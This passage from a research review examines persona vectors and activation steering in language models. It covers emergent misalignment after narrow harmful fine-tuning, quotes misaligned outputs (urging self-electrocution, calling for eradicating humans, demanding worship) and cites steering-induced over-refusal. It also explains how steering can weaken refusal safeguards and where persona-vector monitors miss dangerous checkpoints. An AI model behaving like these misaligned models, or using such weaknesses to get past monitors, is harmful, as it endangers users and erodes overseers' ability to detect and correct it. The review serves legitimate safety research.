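| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

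The curve did better than the averaged direction in seven of eight comparisons on multiple-choice questions, but in only three of eight on open-ended writing, which is closer to how people use a persona. The size of the gains on Phi is also hard to interpret, because the averaged direction may have been too weak a baseline on the multiple-choice questions. It made Phi much sadder and ruder but moved its choices by less than 3 points.

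In Llama, clustering among Curveball's directions did not predict an advantage for Curveball over the single average. The directions for corrigibility formed clusters, which is the best evidence here for several local directions, but corrigibility is also the only multiple-choice behaviour on which the single average did better there.

The length of Curveball's pushes was a better predictor of whether it would beat the average. For power-seeking, self-awareness and wealth-seeking, the pushes tended to be longer for activations farther from their paired targets (rank correlations of 0.38 to 0.54), and Curveball beat the average on all three in Llama. The correlation was −0.42 for corrigibility and between 0 and 0.14 for the open-ended traits. The researchers propose checking this correlation to decide whether Curveball is worth using.

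Curveball is also a poor test of the exemplar account, because it uses one difference between two averages, computed in curved coordinates. If it works, that is evidence for a curved surface, as are the blended personas in *PersonaManifold*.

### Choosing a direction for each input

*IDEEA* uses several directions at each attention head it selects for steering. At each head, it divides the activations of good examples and those of bad examples into the same number of clusters, between two and six. It then pairs each bad cluster with a good one so that the resulting directions agree as closely as possible. For a new input, one version uses the direction of the nearest cluster. Another, called min-perp, uses the direction most closely aligned with the current activation, so that steering changes the activation's own direction as little as possible.

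The main test was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, because a model can be truthful without being useful if it always declines to comment. The table compares the min-perp version with three methods that treat every input alike. One adds a single average at selected attention heads, another adds a single average in the residual stream, and the third, spectral editing, applies a fixed linear transformation.

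| Model | No steering | Average, heads | Average, residual stream | Spectral editing | IDEEA (min-perp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.57 |

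*IDEEA* reports an average gain over no steering of 34% for min-perp and 17% for spectral editing. Much of that gap comes from Gemma 2 2B, where the starting score is so low that a gain of 0.29 is an increase of more than 100%. Over the other five models, both methods average 0.79. Spectral editing doesn't use clusters, but the change it makes still varies with the input, because a linear transformation moves different activations by different amounts.

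The researchers suggest that a single direction tends to push every input toward the kind of truthful answer that is easiest to produce, which in chat models is often a refusal. Llama 2 refused 31% of questions when steered with the average at the attention heads and 8% with min-perp. But it also refused 8% with spectral editing and 15% with a single average in the residual stream. Where the researchers applied the average mattered about as much as whether they split it into several directions.

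Results on other tasks were mixed too. On Llama 3 8B, min-perp turned left-leaning statements into right-leaning ones 51% of the time, compared with 37% for the average at the heads. On the toxicity task, min-perp and the same average both produced safe responses 79% of the time, compared with 85% for the nearest-cluster version.

Two variations of IDEEA bear more directly on the exemplar account. One dropped the fixed pairing and let each input use its own nearest good cluster and nearest bad cluster. Scores fell on all six models, by 0.033 on average. The other also let the data determine the number of clusters at each head, and scores fell by a further 0.041. If steering depended on particular cases, a more local method should have helped, at least with enough data. Instead, scores were higher when the directions had to agree with one another, as they would if the clusters shared a common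 part. But Llama 2 did best with five or six clusters, at or near the largest number tested, so the results don't rule out a benefit from finer division.

*MAST* is the closest of these methods to an exemplar model, although it was designed for models that answer questions about images. It divides the examples from each of four visual tasks into five clusters and represents each cluster by its medoid, the real example closest to the rest. It then compares a new question with all 20 medoids. The three most similar contribute to the steering vector, with weights that rise exponentially with similarity, as in the generalised context model.

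On LLaVA-v1.5, MAST raised average accuracy from 50.9% to 68.0%. A single averaged vector gave 49.7%, and a random vector of matched length gave 52.3%. Another method that used clusters reached only 51.1%, so clustering alone is not enough. The averaged vector's failure is less surprising because it combined four very different tasks, including counting objects and judging depth, which makes it more like an average of four traits than a vector for one persona. MAST gained only 3.4 points on a second model that was already more accurate.

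### What else changes with the direction

We can infer exemplars from these results only if we can show that the gains come from the local directions themselves, because an adaptive method can also gain by pushing some inputs harder than others. Suppose malice scores in neutral responses are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a researcher wants every response to score 2. A constant push of 2 leaves a mean squared error of 1. If the researcher instead pushes responses below 0 by 2.8 and those above 0 by 1.2, the error falls to 0.36. A clustering algorithm would find these two groups and produce two steering vectors, even though the vectors point in the same direction and the persona has a single centre.

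Feng and colleagues took advantage of this without using local directions. In one version of their system, the model first predicts how strongly each trait should appear in its next reply, then adds the ordinary averaged vectors at those strengths. Judges preferred the steered replies to unsteered ones in 73% to 91% of comparisons, depending on the model. The study did not compare this method with steering at a constant strength, so we don't know how much of the gain comes from adjusting the strengths for each reply.

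Adaptive methods can also learn something about the test that has little to do with the persona. Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, kept the averaged vector at each layer but trained a small network to rank which layers to steer for each input, using yes/no questions about six traits. On questions where steering had room to help, steering the top three layers raised the probability of the fitting answer by 26.3 percentage points in Llama and 13.8 in Aya, compared with 22.6 and 13.4 for the best fixed set of three layers.

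The researchers then tried a much cruder method. A classifier predicted whether "yes" or "no" fitted the trait, and each answer had one fixed set of layers. When both methods could adjust the number of layers, the cruder method matched or beat the detailed ranking in 19 of 24 comparisons. Knowing whether the model should say "yes" or "no" accounted for most of the benefit that had seemed to require tailoring to each input.

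The individual inputs did contain some information about which layers worked best. Nelwan and Wicaksono used the correct answer to search every set of three layers, and in all 12 configurations an input's own best set worked better than one taken from another input with the same answer. Their trained network couldn't predict most of that difference. Other adaptive methods need this kind of control before anyone interprets their gains as evidence about how a model represents personas.

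Coherence also depends on where in the model the steering is applied, so incoherent text doesn't necessarily mean that the average has landed between clusters. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, reduced the incoherence while still using an average. They tracked persona vectors from layer to layer and found that the direction changed sharply after one attention layer and then stayed stable. Within that layer, three heads contributed most to all six personas they studied, including evil, humorous and sycophantic ones. Switching off these heads, along with a few in neighbouring layers, greatly reduced the personas while leaving coherence intact.

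Izawa and colleagues then applied the standard averaging recipe to the outputs of just those three heads. They measured the highest average trait score each method could reach while coherence stayed at 80 or above out of 100. For the humorous persona in Qwen2.5-7B, steering the residual stream in the usual place reached 17.8, while steering the heads reached 60.7. Steering the heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 conditions in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama 3.1 8B. The three exceptions in Llama were all attempts to strengthen a harmful persona.

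Each head vector was still a single average, so much of the incoherence must come from adding a vector to the whole residual stream, which carries many other kinds of information. The three heads could also plausibly be where an exemplar-like stage leads into a prototype-like one, if they combine information from many earlier tokens and write the result as one direction. In two larger models, the heads were spread over several layers, so this account may not hold at scale. Standard benchmarks would have missed the incoherence, since for five of the six personas, scores on a general knowledge test changed by at most 0.5%, even at steering strengths where the text was incoherent.

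### Separating one trait from another

Making overlapping trait vectors perpendicular does not always let researchers change one trait without changing others. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tested this method on the Big Five in two models with about 8 billion parameters. A judge scored each trait from 1 to 5, and they compared responses steered in opposite directions. In Llama, steering for openness changed openness by 3.1 points and neuroticism by −3.5. After they made all five vectors perpendicular, the changes were 2.9 and −3.0. Fluency also fell, from 5.0 to about 4.4, when they steered towards openness.

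A short calculation shows why perpendicular vectors needn't have separate effects. Let $v_1$ be the steering vector for openness and $v_2$ the one for neuroticism, and let $r_2$ be the direction that later layers use to decide how neurotic the text will be. To a first approximation, steering for openness changes neuroticism by

$$r_2 \cdot v_1$$

Making the vectors perpendicular sets $v_2 \cdot v_1$ to zero, but $r_2 \cdot v_1$ is then guaranteed to be zero only if $r_2$ is parallel to $v_2$. The model may also have learned from human writing that open-minded characters tend to be calm, in which case any vector that suggests such a character would produce both traits.

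Other studies differ on how much is lost when the overlap between vectors is removed. *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* reports a negligible difference to behaviour, but its Big Five vectors were already almost perpendicular, so there was little overlap to remove. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), strict orthogonality substantially weakened steering, so the researchers separated only pairs of vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.5. They argued that the shared parts help the model to write coherently.

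The effects of trait vectors don't always add, even when the vectors are nearly perpendicular. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) found an average cosine similarity of only 0.08 to 0.09 between trait vectors, yet combining several traits had non-linear effects in one model, Qwen3.5-9B. In Llama, the vector for high conscientiousness pointed away from the direction associated with refusing harmful requests, so steering for this seemingly harmless trait could weaken a safeguard. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) reports that steering for one trait moves the activations into a region that the next trait's vector was not made for, and addresses this by training on a mixture of steered and unsteered data. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) extracts a new direction for each combination of traits instead of adding vectors.

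These results weaken one argument for the prototype account and one for the exemplar account. Successful addition does not show that each trait has a prototype, because only the parts of the sum that later layers respond to affect behaviour. Nor does finding separate clusters in activation space show that the model behaves differently in each, since changing the geometry of trait vectors changed behaviour little.

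### One direction, four tasks

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) disputes that directions correspond to concepts. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. One of the tasks was writing with negative sentiment. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards their own task but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task.

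If a direction stood for a concept, pushing further along it should produce more of that concept, and adding two directions should combine their concepts. Neither holds for Hewitt's vectors. Something similar would happen in a simple model whose later layers respond to a number only when it falls within a certain range. A push of 2 might land in one range and a push of 6 in another, so the two would have different effects.

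Averages of real activations may be better behaved than these vectors, which Hewitt found by optimisation. Hewitt replies that an average in thousands of dimensions is also an odd object, and that trained vectors steer better than averages while damaging the text less. Hewitt also argues that anyone who relies on the distinction should define "natural" and show that the definition excludes these examples. That is a fair demand, but the evidence on averaged vectors still counts. In *PERSONA*, most of them had a steady effect across strengths from −1 to 2. Hewitt's experiments show that this regularity isn't guaranteed, so researchers have to measure it for each vector and trust it only within the measured range.

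The note also makes it harder to compare one average with several directions. If the length of a push can change which behaviour it produces, a method that adapts the length may produce a different behaviour rather than the right amount of the same one. The note doesn't support the exemplar account either, because there is no more reason to think that a local direction represents a concept than that an average does.

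### Traits that steering cannot move

Whether a steering method works depends partly on the trait. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, made averaged vectors for 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait natural if the unsteered model scored at least 70 out of 100 on it and steering added no more than 10 points. They called it steerable if the score started below 70 and rose by at least 10 points, and intractable if the score started low and stayed low or if they couldn't extract a vector.

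By these definitions, 28 of the 53 traits were steerable in Qwen and 18 in gpt-oss. All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as being resourceful, were natural in both models. The traits that rose most were exaggerated or undesirable, and hyperbole rose the most in both models. A psychologist who had not seen the results judged which of 17 traits were desirable in a clinician, and all the natural traits were among those judged desirable.

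Comparing one average with several directions is therefore informative only for some traits. If a model is already highly dependable, neither method can add much, so a tie doesn't show how the model represents dependability. The starting level also affected combinations of traits. Zeng and colleagues added every pair of 19 general traits in Qwen, with both vectors at the highest strength. Both traits survived in 64 pairs, one was lost in 67, and both dropped by more than 20 points in 40. Both traits were steerable in all 40 of those pairs.

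Some pairs of personas may have failed because the total push was too strong, rather than because their sum falls in an empty region. The sum of two perpendicular vectors of equal length is 41% longer than either one. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test random vectors of the same length, which would show how much of the effect is specific to the traits.

### Separating the explanations

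A decisive experiment would steer the same persona with a local method and with one average, using the same heads, extraction responses, average push length and number of tuning runs for both. It would also include three controls, each of which keeps one possible source of the local method's gain.

| Control | What it keeps | If it matches the local method |
|---|---|---|
| The average direction, with the length of each push copied from the local method | Strength that depends on the input | Strength explains the gain |
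| Directions made from random groups of responses instead of clusters | The number of directions and settings | Extra flexibility explains the gain |
| The real local directions, assigned to inputs at random | The clusters themselves | Clusters may matter, but the input doesn't determine which one to use |

The random groups are the most important control. In the example with villains at (1, 4) and manipulators at (1, −4), a large random group contains about as many of each, so its average is close to (1, 0). Steering from the neutral centre towards that average would end about 4 units from either cluster, as it does with the overall average, while directions made from the real clusters would reach them. Results from the real clusters and the random groups should differ greatly if the clusters are real and later layers respond to them, but hardly at all if the gain comes from having more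 vectors to choose from.

Assigning the real directions at random might weaken steering only a little. If all neutral responses form one cluster, the shift towards the villains moves the whole cluster onto the villains, the shift towards the manipulators moves it onto the manipulators, and either shift produces an evil character. The choice of direction matters only if different kinds of evil suit different inputs. For example, the careless adviser might suit a medical question better than the villain would.

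Researchers could distinguish clusters from exemplars by increasing the number of groups until every training response has its own direction, and testing each version on new prompts. If the persona has a few clusters, performance should stop improving once there are enough groups to cover them. If the individual cases matter, performance should keep improving until the directions become too noisy to use.

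The published studies use parts of this design. *MAST* includes random vectors of matched length, *IDEEA* compares local directions with an average at the same kind of site, and Nelwan and Wicaksono separate the predicted answer from the choice of layers. Directions from random groups would be easy to add, since the researchers would only need to reshuffle responses they have already collected.

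## Is a harmful persona one thing or several?

A harmful persona seems to have a common core and several distinct parts. Most of the evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly in general. Training on any kind of harm should bring out every other kind if all harmful behaviour belongs to one prototype, but the damage should stay close to the training examples if the model relies on separate cases, and experiments have found some of both patterns.

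### The insecure-code experiment

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by chance and reported it in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) mention answers that told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and called for humans to be eradicated.

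A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 for alignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the misalignment rates as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 preregistered questions.

The most informative control used nearly identical flawed code but presented it as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the difference must come from what the code implied about its author in each case. This fits the persona selection model, in which training examples are evidence about who the Assistant is. But someone who hands over flawed code without a warning could be a saboteur, a cynic or a careless programmer, and the experiment doesn't show whether the model treats these as one character.

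### Evidence for one direction

Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) studied models that had become misaligned through different training data. For each model, they used the usual method of subtracting the average activations for aligned answers from those for misaligned ones. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, report that the resulting directions had cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Adding a direction from one model to an ordinary model made it misaligned, and removing it from other misaligned models made them more aligned. Soligo and colleagues also found separate vectors for specific kinds of misalignment, so their results do not require a single undivided persona.

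Nadaf looked for the shared part before any harmful training. The same responses were run through Qwen2.5-14B twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the responses were identical, the difference in activations reflected only how the model represented the speaker. Nadaf kept the four main directions of this difference for each of four domains (medicine, finance, sport and code).

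The domains' sets of directions overlapped by 0.51 on average, on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.0008 for random sets. This is very strong evidence that the domains' sets have a shared part. The rest, which is about the same size, could be specific to each domain, although sampling error would account for some of it.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing these directions from its activations throughout training. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. So the shared part can produce broad misalignment and seems necessary for the model to become misaligned.

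Three details weaken the case for a single evil persona. First, when the directions were removed during training, the model also failed to learn the bad advice, so the removal may have prevented it from playing any bad character. Second, when Nadaf removed the directions only after training, misalignment fell by just 36%. The rest may depend on other directions, or removal at that stage may be a weaker intervention. Third, the extraction contrasted recklessness with caution, and reckless advice can get a very low alignment score without any malice. Careless and malicious personas may therefore have less in common than the scores suggest.

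### Why the broad lesson is easier

Training on flawed code could in principle teach a model only to write flawed code. According to Li and colleagues, a second paper by Soligo and colleagues (2026) argues that this narrow lesson is harder to learn than the broad one. Beckmann and Butlin describe related work in which training reduced the loss faster by moving the model along persona directions than by teaching it the narrow behaviour. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports a similar difficulty in one model and one domain, where none of the 29 learning-rate schedules tried gave better broad alignment with a similar or lower training loss.

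Broad misbehavior after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples is hard for a pure exemplar account to explain, since that account predicts that new harmful cases will mainly affect similar questions. But it doesn't establish a prototype. Beckmann and Butlin point out that a simple fine-tuning method can learn to add one constant vector to every activation, which amounts to steering. A model that misbehaves only on medical questions has to detect those questions as well as change its answers. Misbehaving on all questions may be easier to learn just because it doesn't require that detection, even if the constant vector is an average of several different harmful characters.

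### Where the shared direction fails

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison of directions with more varied training data. The table shows average cosine similarities between directions from models trained on different datasets. The "Aesthetic" dataset contains unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and training on it also causes some misalignment.

| Training data compared | Model | Cosine similarity |
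|---|---|---|
| Medical advice and financial advice | Olmo | 0.77 |
| Medical advice and insecure code | Olmo | −0.04 |
| Financial advice and insecure code | Olmo | 0.18 |
| Medical advice and aesthetic tastes | Qwen | 0.80 |
| Medical advice and the same advice rewritten as code | Qwen | 0.46 |
| Medical advice and aesthetic tastes rewritten as code | Qwen | −0.12 |

Rewriting the aesthetic tastes as code, without changing their content, reduced the similarity from 0.80 to −0.12. Format therefore has a large effect on similarity, and insecure code may not bring out a different kind of evil from bad advice. Changing the format also roughly halved the rate of misalignment, and a direction made from fewer or milder misaligned answers is noisier, which would lower the similarity further. Nadaf's directions avoid much of this problem because they come from the same contrast between speakers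 in every domain, which may be why the code direction shared the common component there.

Removing the wrong direction can make a model more misaligned. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing its own misalignment direction reduced the misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%. This result comes from one pair of models, and removing a random direction would show how much of the increase is specific to the insecure-code direction.

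Li and colleagues also found that misaligned fine-tuned models give less harmful answers to questions farther from their training data. For 822 questions that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way, they measured how far the original model's activation lay from its average activation on the training prompts. The rank correlation between this distance and the harmfulness of the fine-tuned model's answers averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they instead prompted models to be evil, the correlation averaged about −0.08 on a similar set of questions. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to a general evil persona.

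The correlation of −0.73 is probably stronger than it would be for single questions, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer. It also doesn't show how many personas a model has, since a model might have a single evil character that appears more readily on questions resembling its training data. The exemplar account predicts that behaviour will fade with distance, but the researchers measured distance from an average, as in a prototype model.

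### Toxic, sarcastic and understated

The best evidence that a harmful persona has several parts comes from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight domains, including health, law and car maintenance. For each domain, they used one set of obviously wrong advice, such as never to see a doctor, and one set of subtly wrong advice with more technical detail. They also repeated the insecure-code experiment. They then used a sparse autoencoder to break the models' activations into 2.1 million features, and searched for features that became more active after training and changed misalignment when used for steering.

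The strongest feature was a "toxic persona" feature, which responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. It was active in every misaligned model in the study. Several of the next strongest features involve sarcasm, and their activity depended on the training data.

| Training data | Features raised | Distinctive behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously wrong advice | Toxic persona, sarcasm and satire, sarcasm in fiction | More satirical or absurd answers |
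| Subtly wrong advice | Toxic persona, understatement | Fewer suggestions to break the law |
| Insecure code | Toxic persona, within the most unusual overall pattern | More talk of control and privacy violations, fewer wrong answers |

A large dictionary of features can divide one concept among several entries, so ten features need not mean ten personas. The directions of these features were also more alike than those of random features, as they would be if they shared a component. Their effects are more informative. Steering with the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, whereas steering with the sarcasm and satire feature did. A single harmful direction could not produce both results. None of the fine-tuned models matched the effect of steering with any one feature, so each seems to combine several.

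*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open models. Three features in Gemma 2 9B produced quite different answers to the same prompt. One led the model to declare "One world, one people, all worshipping me", another to lay down moral rules for men and women, and the third to rally people to a collective cause. But most of the features that caused misalignment shared a theme of pursuing power and treating ethical limits as obstacles.

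The features that cause misalignment most strongly are not always the best ones to suppress. In Gemma 2 and Qwen, suppressing the strongest feature failed to restore good behaviour across all the training domains, while suppressing Gemma 2's "worship me" feature reduced misalignment to about 1%. Vetter and colleagues suggest that suppression works best when the feature matches the one behind a particular model's misalignment. If every harmful model used the same prototype, there would be no need to choose a feature for each model.

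In a search of a million web pages, the features related to villains and domination activated on a few topics, such as fictional characters, while the sarcastic ones activated on mocking text across many topics. The term "harmful persona" may therefore cover both characters and ways of speaking.

### Models with the same score can do different harm

If harmful personas have distinct parts, two models could be equally misaligned overall but in different ways. To test this, Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets, producing 104 fine-tuned models. They compared each one with its original version on eight separate kinds of harm: abusive content, hostility to humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy. They left out questions from the same domain as the training data.

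The usual misalignment rate, based on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the average increase across all eight harms, but it accounted for only about 60% of the variance in the models' profiles of harm. Among 1,317 pairs of models with the same rate, the largest difference on any one harm was typically 0.28, on a scale where 1 is the greatest possible increase. Measurement noise alone would give a difference of about 0.07.

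A common core would explain why one number predicts so much, and subtypes would explain much of the rest. But the unexplained 40% doesn't measure how large the subtypes are, because it includes noise and the eight questions may be too few to detect mild misalignment. For example, models trained on insecure code averaged a rate of zero on these questions, although discrimination had increased by 0.18.

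Harmful training may also damage personas in general. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* reports that harmful training made models' answers more extreme and less consistent when they answered the same question repeatedly under the same persona. Some of the variation between harms could therefore come from one unstable character rather than several distinct ones. The measurements can also mislead. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a misaligned model's apparent recovery after training on a few good examples came largely from a difference in the length of the training responses.

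### Hitler or a villain?

In another experiment from 2025, Betley, Jorio Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on biographical facts that were individually harmless but together pointed to Adolf Hitler. The model began to identify as Hitler and give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. It might have recalled one particular man, as the exemplar account suggests, or the facts might have activated a general type, such as the tyrant.

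*Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested the same models under several system prompts. With no prompt, the models identified as Hitler 31% of the time and gave misaligned answers 11% of the time. Telling them to be funny when role-playing raised the rate of identifying as Hitler to 69%, and telling them to adopt an unexpected character reduced it to zero. The rate of misaligned answers ranged only from 3% to 19% across the prompts, with no clear pattern, so the models gave some misaligned answers even under the prompt that stopped them from identifying as Hitler.

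The model probably uses the name Hitler because it recalls him in particular, since a general type of tyrant would have no reason to have that name. Its misaligned answers are harder to explain. The model could draw on Hitler's opinions without using his name, or the facts about him could have strengthened the same general harmful persona that bad medical advice does. The content of the answers would help to distinguish these explanations. Recall should produce Hitler's own ideology and his harmless tastes, while a general persona should produce the stereotypically villainous answers that other misaligned models give, such as plans to rob a bank.

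Sturgeon and colleagues put up to 32 biographical facts about an unnamed person in a prompt, and used shuffled facts from several people as a control. Another test would be to mix facts about several dictators in the same way. The mixture describes no real person, so it should have little effect if the model recalls an individual, but it should work about as well as one dictator's biography if the facts activate a general type.

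### What predicts how far a persona spreads

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues measured how behaviour learned in one domain spreads to others. They fine-tuned five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to be unsafe or sycophantic. They trained the unsafe models on bad advice about medicine or extreme sports, and also tested them on cooking, cybersecurity, do-it-yourself and social advice. The sycophantic models learned from legal or medical conversations.

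The rate of bad behaviour in the training domain predicted the rate elsewhere. Mukherjee and colleagues converted both rates with the inverse of the normal distribution function, $\Phi^{-1}$, and found that they lay close to a straight line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

For each pair of domains, models of different families and sizes followed roughly the same line. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along that line. For a model left out of the fit, the line typically accounted for 94% of the variance in sycophancy and 67% in unsafe advice.

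A single harmful direction would produce such a line. Suppose training changes one quantity $u$, the model's position along that direction, and the model answers a question badly when $u$ exceeds the question's threshold. If the thresholds in a domain are normally distributed with mean $t$ and standard deviation $s$, the rate of bad answers is $\Phi((u - t)/s)$. Eliminating $u$ from the formulas for the two domains gives

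$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) = \frac{t_{\text{in}} - t_{\text{out}}}{s_{\text{out}}} + \frac{s_{\text{in}}}{s_{\text{out}}}\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

On this account, any two models with the same rate of bad behaviour in the training domain must have the same rate elsewhere. Mukherjee and colleagues found an exception for unsafe advice. The bad behaviour spread less when they trained only the last three layers of a model than when they trained only the first three. The slopes from medicine to do-it-yourself were 0.37 for late-layer training and 0.63 for early-layer training. If both lines had an intercept of −0.5, a model that gave unsafe medical advice 98% of the time would give unsafe do-it-yourself advice 60% of the time after late-layer training and 79% after early-layer training. Late layers must therefore be able to learn something specific to medicine, as well as what the domains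 share.

Sycophancy spread almost completely across domains, whichever layers were trained, so it looks more like one prototype than unsafe advice does. However, the sycophancy examples closely resemble each other across domains. In each, a user gives a name and states a false belief, so the model may have had little new to generalise to.

They also steered an unmodified Qwen2.5-14B with the average difference in activations between unsafe and safe medical answers, taken from a fine-tuned copy. Steering at middle layers had the greatest effect both on medical questions and in other domains, which is further evidence of a shared part. But the choice of layer to steer did not consistently affect how far the behaviour spread, while the choice of layers to train did. Steering adds the same vector to every activation, whereas training can make the change depend on the question. An averaged vector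 may therefore capture the shared part of a harmful persona and miss the part that training confines to one domain.

### A test with held-out harms

A common core with subtypes fits these results better than one undivided prototype or a collection of unrelated cases. It explains why bad advice in different domains produces similar directions, and why models with the same overall score do different kinds of harm. But it could fit almost any mixture of similarity and difference, so it needs a test that could prove it wrong.

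Researchers could make a vector from seven of the eight kinds of harm that Domingues and colleagues measured, weighting them equally, and test it on the eighth. Suppose each kind shifts activations by 5 units from harmless responses, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that, if there is a common core, each shift combines a shared part of length 3 with a part of length 4 particular to that harm, and that the shared part and all the particular parts are at right angles to one another. The accounts then predict quite different results for the eighth kind.

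| Account | Separation, included harms | Separation, held-out harm | Accuracy, held-out harm | Held-out shift left after removing the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 5 | 5 | 99% | 0 |
| Common core with subtypes | 3.4 | 2.7 | 91% | 4.2 |
| Separate kinds with no core | 1.9 | 0 | 50% | 5 |

Suppose researchers build a vector from seven harms and test it on a harm they left out. If the harms share a common core, the vector would detect the new harm fairly well, but removing the vector would leave most of that harm's shift in place. If the model relies on individual cases, the vector should also fail on many new examples of the seven included harms. The held-out harm has to differ in kind from the included ones. Deception and hallucination both involve false statements, so researchers should hold them out together.

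Repeating the test with fewer harms in the average would test the common-core account more strictly. On that account, the parts specific to each subtype partly cancel in an average, so the separation for a held-out harm should rise from 1.8 with a vector made from one harm to 2.2 with two and 2.7 with seven, and approach 3 with many more. If there is one prototype, the separation should be 5 even with one harm, and if there is no core, it should stay at zero however many harms are averaged.

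## When does an averaged persona vector mislead a safety intervention?

An averaged persona vector can mislead both monitoring and steering. A monitor whose vector comes mostly from villains can miss an atypical case, such as a careless adviser. A monitor can also raise a false alarm about a harmless character that resembles a harmful one. Steering can push a model into a state that matches no real character, or shift its behavior in the wrong direction on some inputs even as the average result improves. An average works best for keeping a model close to its default assistant, and worst for catching kinds of harm that nobody anticipated when building the vector.

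### Monitoring conversations and training runs

Anthropic tested monitoring by projection with system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. Projections onto the persona vector were higher for prompts that led the model to show the trait.

A strong correlation in such a test can overstate how useful the monitor will be. Suppose each prompt sets a level of evil, with a variance of 4 across prompts, and the projection and the judge's score each equal that level plus independent noise with a variance of 1. The correlation across all prompts is $4/(4+1) = 0.8$, but within any one prompt it is zero, because the monitor detects only differences between prompts. A deployed chatbot often has a single system prompt, so researchers should also calculate the correlation within each prompt.

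Karny and colleagues wrote prompts at five levels of each trait and found that projections generally rose with the level, but only weakly for hallucination. They attribute this exception to the complexity of hallucination. The model may represent inventing a source and guessing a date very differently, in which case a single direction would represent both poorly.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, measured the error rates of monitors that predict misalignment during training. They fine-tuned four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and examined a checkpoint every ten steps. For each checkpoint, they averaged the activations over 115 neutral prompts, measured how far this average had moved along one or more trait vectors, and used that movement to predict how often the checkpoint would give misaligned answers.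 They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if its actual rate was above 6%. The table covers 468 checkpoints trained on datasets that were not used to set up the monitors.

| Vectors | Prediction method | Dangerous copies missed | Safe copies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One evil persona vector | Linear | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Seven traits, such as honesty and power-seeking | Linear | 16.6% | 21.1% |
| Seven traits | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% |

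The evil vector rarely missed a dangerous copy but flagged a quarter of the safe ones. If 1 copy in 100 were dangerous, only about 1 in 27 of its alarms would be correct, compared with 1 in 3 for the best monitor. That many false alarms may be acceptable if an alarm triggers a more thorough test, but not if an alarm stops the training run.

Using seven vectors did not help when the prediction was linear. A weighted sum of seven projections is itself a projection on one direction, so it has the same limitation as a single vector. The improvement came from the random forest, which combines many decision trees and can respond to particular combinations of traits. Two training runs on Llama moved the model about equally far along the main direction of change, but one led to misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%, a difference that distance along that direction does not explain.

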